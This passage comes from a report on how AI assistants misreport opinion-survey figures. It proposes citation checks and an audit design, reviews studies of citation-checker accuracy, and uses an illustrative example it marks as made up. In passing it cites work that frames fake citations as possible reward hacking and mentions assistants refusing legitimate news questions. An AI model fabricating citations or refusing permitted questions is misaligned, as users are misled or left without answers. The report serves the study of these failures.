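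The assistant would still have to request the right row. In the VersionRAG study, the strongest model classified 92% of questions correctly, but it had only three types of question to choose from. An archive might contain dozens of similarly worded survey questions about divorce. Good results on official statistics would therefore be weak evidence of good results on surveys, since a country has one official unemployment rate for a given month but can have any number of survey results on the same subject. A fair test would include questions that differ only in wording or population, and some for which the database has no suitable survey.

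Many archives store individual answers instead of finished percentages, which adds another step. Suppose the 2025 survey interviewed 600 people aged 50 or over, of whom 52% called divorce wrong, and 400 younger people, of whom 30% did. A simple count gives

(312 + 120) / 1,000 = 43.2%

But if the two age groups are equally large in the population, each should count for half:

0.5 × 52% + 0.5 × 30% = 41%

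Pollsters correct for such imbalances with weights, and AAPOR requires them to explain how they calculated the weights. An assistant that ignored the weights would report a figure the pollster never published, even if it gave the right dates and source.

Archives can also lag behind published results. AAPOR's code lets researchers hold back a dataset for up to a year after publishing their findings. During that year, the archive might have only the 2017 data while the 2025 result is already on the pollster's website. An assistant with a database connection should therefore search the web too, and compare the fieldwork dates of what it finds.

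### Cost, closed archives and missing surveys

The computing needed to store better dates is cheap. The VersionRAG researchers spent $0.17 on language-model processing to index 34 documents totaling more than 700 pages. At that rate, a million pages would cost about $240. An alternative system that built a more general map of the same documents cost $6.67. The paper reports that VersionRAG used 97% fewer tokens (the pieces of text that models process) than the alternative, but its own counts of 186,000 and 2.97 million give 94%. The saving in money was 97%.

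Having people check the data would cost far more than the computing. If software misreads even one page in twenty, people would have to correct 50,000 errors in a million pages. It would make sense to start with the large repeated surveys, whose figures are copied on many other pages, and to enter each survey's details once instead of extracting them from every page that mentions it.

Some archives require a login or payment, and an assistant may not be able to tell in advance. In the 2020 count of datasets, 44% of the descriptions had a download link, 35% specified a licence, and only 3% indicated whether access was free. But an archive that restricts its data files can still publish descriptions of them. A description with fieldwork dates is enough to show that a newer survey exists, even if the assistant can't see the result. The assistant could then give the older figure with its date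 and direct the user to the newer survey.

Free copies of the main results often exist elsewhere. Under the British rules, for instance, the full tables should be on the pollster's website or available on request. An assistant should record the survey's title and pollster as well as the link, because addresses change quickly. Only 63% of the 14 million dataset addresses Google had collected by June 2019 were still in its collection ten months later.

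Some of these measures could hide the fact that a country has no recent survey. In a ledger like MemStrata's, a fact stays marked as current until a new value replaces it. If Ruritania's last survey had been in 2017, the 58% figure would still be marked as current in 2026. Ranking pages by recency wouldn't solve this either, because the only relevant page would come first however old it was.

The system therefore needs to check a figure's age as well as its rank. It could use the rule of thumb for age to set a limit for each subject. If the best result is older than that limit, the system could search again with the pollster's name and without a year in the query. If the second search finds nothing newer, the system can note beside the 58% that two searches found no later survey.

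## Checks on the finished answer

A model can misreport a survey even when the search supplies the right one with the right dates. The system can catch some of these mistakes by checking each opinion figure in the draft before the user sees it. When a check fails, the system can correct the wrong detail, state what is missing alongside the figure, or withhold the figure and tell the user what it did and didn't find.

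| Check | The figure passes if | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Link | The cited page opens | Look for another copy. Qualify the figure if the page merely blocks software; withhold it if no source turns up |
| Number | The page gives this number for this question and population | Correct it from the page or the original report; otherwise withhold it |
| Pollster | The answer names whoever did the interviews | Correct the name. Qualify the figure if only the sponsor's name is available; withhold it if neither is |
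| Fieldwork dates | The answer says when the interviews took place | Look in the original report. If it gives only a release date, say that the interviews were earlier |
| Tense | The verb fits the fieldwork dates | Correct the verb |
| Later survey | A search finds no newer comparable survey | Correct the answer by leading with the newer result |

### What each check involves

Links fail often enough to be worth testing. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) found that 5% to 18% of the links from ten models and research agents didn't open. Between 3% and 13% of all links didn't open and also had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, so they had probably never existed. In a separate test across 32 fields, the failure rate was highest in theology, at 11.4%, and lowest in business,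 at 5.4%. Links may therefore fail more often in answers about religious belief, although theology and survey questions may lead to different websites.

When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing links, the share of dead links in their final answers fell below 1%. Another 10% to 20% remained unclassified because of paywalls, timeouts and sites that block software. In a sample of 600 unclassified links, 89% were live, or blocked but accessible, in an ordinary browser. A system that withheld every figure whose link failed an automatic test would therefore discard many good sources. Tests of whether a source exists have the same weakness. The test in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) agreed with human labels only 46% of the time, partly because it didn't distinguish works that don't exist from works its databases didn't cover.

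A working link is weak evidence that the page supports the number. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested research agents built on 14 models in *Cited but Not Verified*. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on the right subject, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims.

Finding the number on the cited page isn't enough, because it may measure something else. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined papers written by AI research agents and found 53 unsupported figures in its samples, 47 of which were real values from a different experiment, measure or run. The equivalent error with a survey is giving a percentage from the wrong question or age group.

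*LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) describes software that compares the company, the reporting period, the definition of the measure and several other details before it accepts a number as evidence for or against a claim. This check could be adapted to surveys by comparing the question, population, fieldwork dates and pollster. If they don't match, the number neither supports nor refutes the claim.

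Software has to convert relative dates to years before it can check the tense. In Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, for example, "Last year" means 2024 and "this spring" means 2025.

The search for a later survey is the only check that can catch an outdated figure whose original source is accurate. The search should be narrow and cover the survey's question and population as well as the year. When Onweller and colleagues raised the number of tool calls, such as searches and page visits, from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. A separate short search for each figure might avoid some of that decline.

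### A flawed sentence and its repair

Suppose the draft reads, "According to a 2024 *Strelsau Herald* poll, 58% of Ruritanians think divorce is wrong", and links to the 2024 country comparison.

| Check | What the system finds | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Link | The page opens | None |
| Number | The page gives 58% but no question wording | Follow the links to the Hentzau Foundation's report, which has the wording |
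| Pollster | Strelsau Opinion did the interviews | Replace the newspaper's name |
| Fieldwork dates | 3 March to 9 April 2017 | Replace 2024 |
| Tense | "Think" presents the figure as current | Use the past tense for 2017 |
| Later survey | The same pollster repeated the question in spring 2025 | Lead with the new result and give the change |

With the made-up details of the 2025 survey filled in, the repaired version might read:

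> Between 10 March and 11 April 2025, Strelsau Opinion asked 1,000 Ruritanian adults, "Is divorce morally wrong, or not?" Forty-one percent said it was, 53% said it wasn't and 6% gave no answer. The share who called it wrong was 52% among people aged 50 and over and 30% among younger adults. In spring 2017, the overall share was 58%.

The age split is useful because "41% of Ruritanians" could describe a country where every age group is divided or one where the generations disagree. Here they disagree by 22 points, a gap much larger than chance would explain. The system should say whether the figure rose or fell only because the question, population and method stayed the same.

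The *Washington Times* claim about Egypt could be rewritten as "Between November 2011 and January 2012, 74% of Egyptian Muslims told Pew that they favoured making sharia the official law". If the search finds no later survey with a comparable question, the answer should say so and not claim that support has risen or fallen.

### How well automatic checkers perform

An automatic citation checker is usually another language model that reads a claim and its cited page, then decides whether the page supports the claim. Researchers have measured how accurate such checkers are, though not specifically on survey figures.

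Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, tested eight models on 624 pairs of claims and citations from a single long report. They had deliberately altered about 60% of the report's claims, for example by inserting wrong dates, wrong numbers or old information presented as current. People reviewed all the reference labels. The main measure was

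F1 = 2 × good citations accepted / (2 × good citations accepted + bad citations accepted + good citations rejected)

The eight models scored between 0.65 and 0.75 on judging whether the page supported the claim, where a perfect checker scores 1. Those scores are too close together to say which model was best. The models rejected roughly 86% to nearly 100% of the altered claims, depending on the kind of alteration. Claims that credited the wrong person or organisation were among the hardest to catch. But the models also rejected 18% to 47% of the good citations.

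Suppose an assistant cites 1,000 survey figures, 800 right and 200 wrong, and the checker rejects 90% of the wrong ones and 30% of the right ones.

| | Shown | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Right figures | 560 | 240 |
| Wrong figures | 20 | 180 |

Errors fall from 20% of all the figures to 3.4% of those shown (20 / 580). But 57% of the rejected figures are right (240 / 420), so a rejected figure should be checked again before the system withholds it. *Cited but Not Verified* also used a language model to judge support, after people had reviewed 50 to 100 of its judgments, so a strict checker may have made its results look worse than they were.

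Other studies compared checkers with people. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) tested GPT-4o on answers from a research competition, and *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) had 15 researchers grade the same claims as a model. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared three models with two human annotators. The checker in *GANDR* (2026) works on legal answers.

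| Study | What the checker decided | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* | Full, partial or no support | 56%, or 72% when people edited existing labels |
| *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* | Whether a citation supports the claim | 75% |
| *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* | Whether the source supports the claim | 80% to 95% |
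| *GANDR* | Which of four verdicts applies | 46% |

A checker tends to agree with people less often when it has more verdicts to choose from. The legal checker flagged 87.5% of the claims that people questioned, and people agreed with 80% of its flags, but it often chose a different verdict from theirs. A survey system would also need to choose the right verdict, because a wrong year calls for a correction, while a missing source may call for withholding the figure. People are an imperfect standard too, since when GPT-4o and the original human judge disagreed in the competition study, a second human judge sided with GPT-4o more often than with the first.

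Some checkers are too strict and others too lenient. *Peerify* (2026) analysed 150 cases in which checkers failed to recognise a fully supported claim. In 55% of them, the checker found the right passage but marked the claim down over a detail such as an exact count. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, by contrast, the model was more lenient than the researchers in 85% of their disagreements about full support.

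The best results come from *AtomCite* (2026), a system that checks citations to particular pages of long documents. It caught 97% to 99% of the errors that two people had independently confirmed, and every error it missed was a claim that the page partly supported. Many survey errors are of that kind, such as a correct percentage given with the wrong year.

### Where checkers fail on numbers and dates

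*Evaluation-as-Search* (2026) planted one error in each of 239 correct answers about meeting transcripts. The checker caught 93 of 95 errors that named the wrong speaker but only 44 of 56 changed numbers (79%), the lowest rate for any kind of error. It caught all 12 errors of time, but even a checker that missed one error in five would catch all 12 about 7% of the time.

A number can be right while the citation points to the wrong year. Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) tested this with financial tables in *Same-Number Citation Swaps*. For one question about 2010, the table showed an index value of 191 for both 2010 and 2011. When the researchers moved the citation from the 2010 cell to the 2011 cell, the checker still gave it a probability of support near 0.95. The checker accepted four of six such wrong citations and withheld two of six valid alternatives. The test is too small to give a reliable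 rate, but there are many chances to make the same mistake with surveys. For example, Malaysia's 86% figure for sharia appears in both the 2011–12 and the 2022 results.

*Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) reports that models that check legal citations accept references to the right case but the wrong page. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) lists confusion about time among the main errors of a small checker. The system in *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (Sinha and Shrestha, 2026) scored 59 out of 100 overall on claims with numbers or dates, but only 13 on claims with conflicting evidence. Two surveys that disagree would create such a conflict. The last two results come from small models, so stronger ones may do better.

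A citation checker only compares the answer with the cited page, so even one with a better model will miss some errors. If the country comparison itself wrongly dates the 58% to 2024, the checker will approve "In 2024, 58% of Ruritanians thought divorce was wrong". It will also approve an accurate quotation from 2017, even if later surveys found something different. The system has to check the original report to catch the first error and run a new search to catch the second.

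### Whether readers can check for themselves

Assistants display links so that readers can check an answer, but few readers open them. Pew studied the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. *Google A.I. Summaries and Search Traffic* quotes figures showing that people clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when Google showed an AI summary and in 15% when it didn't. They clicked a link inside the summary in 1% of visits, or about 126 of the 12,593 searches with a summary. TechSpot's *Google's AI Overviews cut link clicks by almost 50%* reports that Google often argues that people do click those links.

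People report clicking more often than Pew recorded. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) describes a British survey by Ipsos in which 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in an answer, compared with 34% for a Google search with an AI summary and 37% for Google's AI Mode. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), 33% of people who had seen AI search answers said they always or often clicked the links, and 37% said they sometimes did. These figures count people, while Pew's count visits, so they can't be compared directly. Pew's are the better guide to behaviour because they don't depend on memory.

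Click rates are easy to misreport. The Decoder reports that in the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, 4% of all respondents in 27 markets always or often clicked from chatbots to original sources, compared with 19% for search engines. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, gives 42% for chatbot users. These figures are consistent because about 10% of people use chatbots for news each week, and 42% of 10% is roughly 4%. An answer that gave either percentage without its population would mislead. The headline of The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link* makes a similar mistake by turning 1% of visits into 1% of users, and a checker that only matched numbers would miss the error.

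A respected pollster's name could make a misdated figure more convincing, and readers may be less likely to check it. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) reports that, in the same Ipsos survey, more than 90% of people trusted an AI answer if they completely trusted the source it cited. The share was about 25% if they felt neutral about the source and 10% if they completely distrusted it.

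Readers who open the link may find only the percentage, because many pages omit the fieldwork dates. Checking a figure before publishing it or basing a vote on it is still worthwhile, but ordinary users of an assistant will rarely do it.

### Clutter, missing answers and false authority

An answer can include the date and the pollster's name without much clutter. The full repair of the divorce sentence is long, but a short version is only five words longer than the flawed original: "In spring 2025, 41% of Ruritanians told Strelsau Opinion that divorce is morally wrong, down from 58% in 2017." The question wording and age split could go in a panel beside the text. In *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026), 28 of 203 reviewers of academic papers suggested help of this kind, such as a pop-up card or sidebar with details of the source. The date should stay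 in the sentence, because people who rarely open links may not open panels either.

Withholding figures could also leave people without an answer. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* counts refusing a legitimate news question as a failure, along with an over-confident tone. The system can avoid both by withholding the number and saying, "I found a figure, but I couldn't trace it to a survey." If a figure is old but its source is known, the system only needs to add the date and a warning.

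Blocking a claim often leads to a better one. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) went through software that blocked publication until every quantitative claim about an outside source matched a quotation from that source. Five of the 15 claims in the first draft failed, one because the source contradicted it and four because they went further than the evidence. The author corrected all five. An assistant has only seconds to make such corrections, so it would probably have to withhold more claims.

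The hardest objection to answer is that precise details can make a weak survey look strong. Sinha and Shrestha describe a "numeric-truth effect", in which a statement seems more credible because it contains numbers, and exact dates might add to this effect. The fake polls of 2026 also showed that a dishonest firm can supply a convincing survey record. Readers can learn from fieldwork dates when people answered, but not how well the sample represents the country. For a weak survey, the answer should give the method with the date, as in "in an online poll that anyone could join, 44% said". If nobody can establish how the pollster chose its respondents, the system should disclose that or leave the figure out.

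### Who should do the checking

Only the company that runs an assistant can check an answer before the user sees it, and cost is a weak excuse for not doing so. The cheapest checker that Leung and colleagues tested cost about 1/49 as much per decision as the most expensive, and its results on factual support weren't clearly worse.

AI companies mostly point to improvements in their own products, as OpenAI did when it told Full Fact that newer models make fewer errors. Full Fact reports that the chief executive of Microsoft AI told the BBC there is broad agreement on independent auditors with access to companies' systems, and said these auditors should not be embedded within the companies. He was talking about safety, and it is unclear whether he would say the same about the accuracy of everyday answers.

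Full Fact agrees that companies shouldn't assess their own work, and plans to publish more assessments over the next year. The public broadcasters behind the toolkit want every key claim to have a source that contains it and that readers can easily open. The AOP, a trade body for British online publishers, also wants technology companies to act. In *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (2026), it complains that users who trust a source are more likely to accept the AI answer without visiting the source. Publishers lose income when that happens, so they would gain from rules that send readers to their pages. A rule requiring AI answers to include fieldwork dates would help readers whether or not they opened the source.

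Outside checks are useful even though a company can test every answer itself, because the company has a reason to overlook awkward results and outsiders can publish what they find. But outsiders can test only a sample, so their checks don't replace the company's.

### An audit of survey answers

Auditors would first need an answer key to measure how often assistants misdate or misattribute surveys. They could follow the example of Parikh and colleagues, who drew five polls at random from an archive and listed each one's fieldwork dates, population, sample size and interview method. Parikh and colleagues also worked with AI answers that carried a timestamp and a note on whether the model could search the web. A larger audit would add the exact question wording, the pollster and any later comparable survey.

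Graders would then score each part of the answer separately. The last column applies the scores to the flawed sentence about divorce.

| Score | What graders compare | "According to a 2024 *Strelsau Herald* poll, 58% …" |
|---|---|---|
| Value | The percentage with the survey's result | Right for 2017 |
| Date | The stated or implied date with the fieldwork dates | Wrong |
| Source | The named organisation with the pollster | Wrong |
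| Currency | The survey with the newest comparable one | Wrong |

A single grade would hide these differences. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which a sentence earns 1 point if the cited text fully supports it, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. The flawed sentence and one with the right pollster but the wrong year would both earn 0.5. Auditors also need to separate wrong dates from invented sources. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* classifies a citation of a real work as real if it gives the wrong year, but as fabricated if it gives another work's authors.

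About 400 independent answers from each assistant would give a margin of error of roughly 5 points:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) = 0.049

This is the margin for an error rate near 50%. At 10%, it would be 2.9 points.

The answers have to be independent, which in practice means 400 different questions. Suppose auditors instead asked 40 questions on ten days each. If answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.5, the design effect would be

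1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5 = 5.5

The 400 answers would then carry only as much information as 73 independent ones, and the margin would grow to 11.5 points. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) addresses the same problem in a test of software that reads technical datasheets. Its detector raised no false alarms in 207 results. If the results had been independent, the true false-alarm rate could have been at most about 1.4%, but because they came in groups, the limit was 4% per group or about 11% per claim.

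Repeating questions is still useful for showing whether an assistant gives the 2025 survey figure one day and the 2017 figure the next. Auditors could ask 40 of the 400 questions daily for ten days in five languages, for a total of 2,000 answers per assistant. They should report these results separately from the main error rate. To compare languages with the same precision, they would need about 400 different questions in each language, and someone would have to check that each translation still matched the pollster's question.

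The mix of questions matters as much as their number. If every question concerned a famous survey with a recent result, the assistants would look better than they are in ordinary use. The audit should also include subjects with only an old survey, surveys whose newest round appeared in the past month, and questions no pollster has asked. An assistant passes those last questions only if it gives no percentage and says it found no survey.
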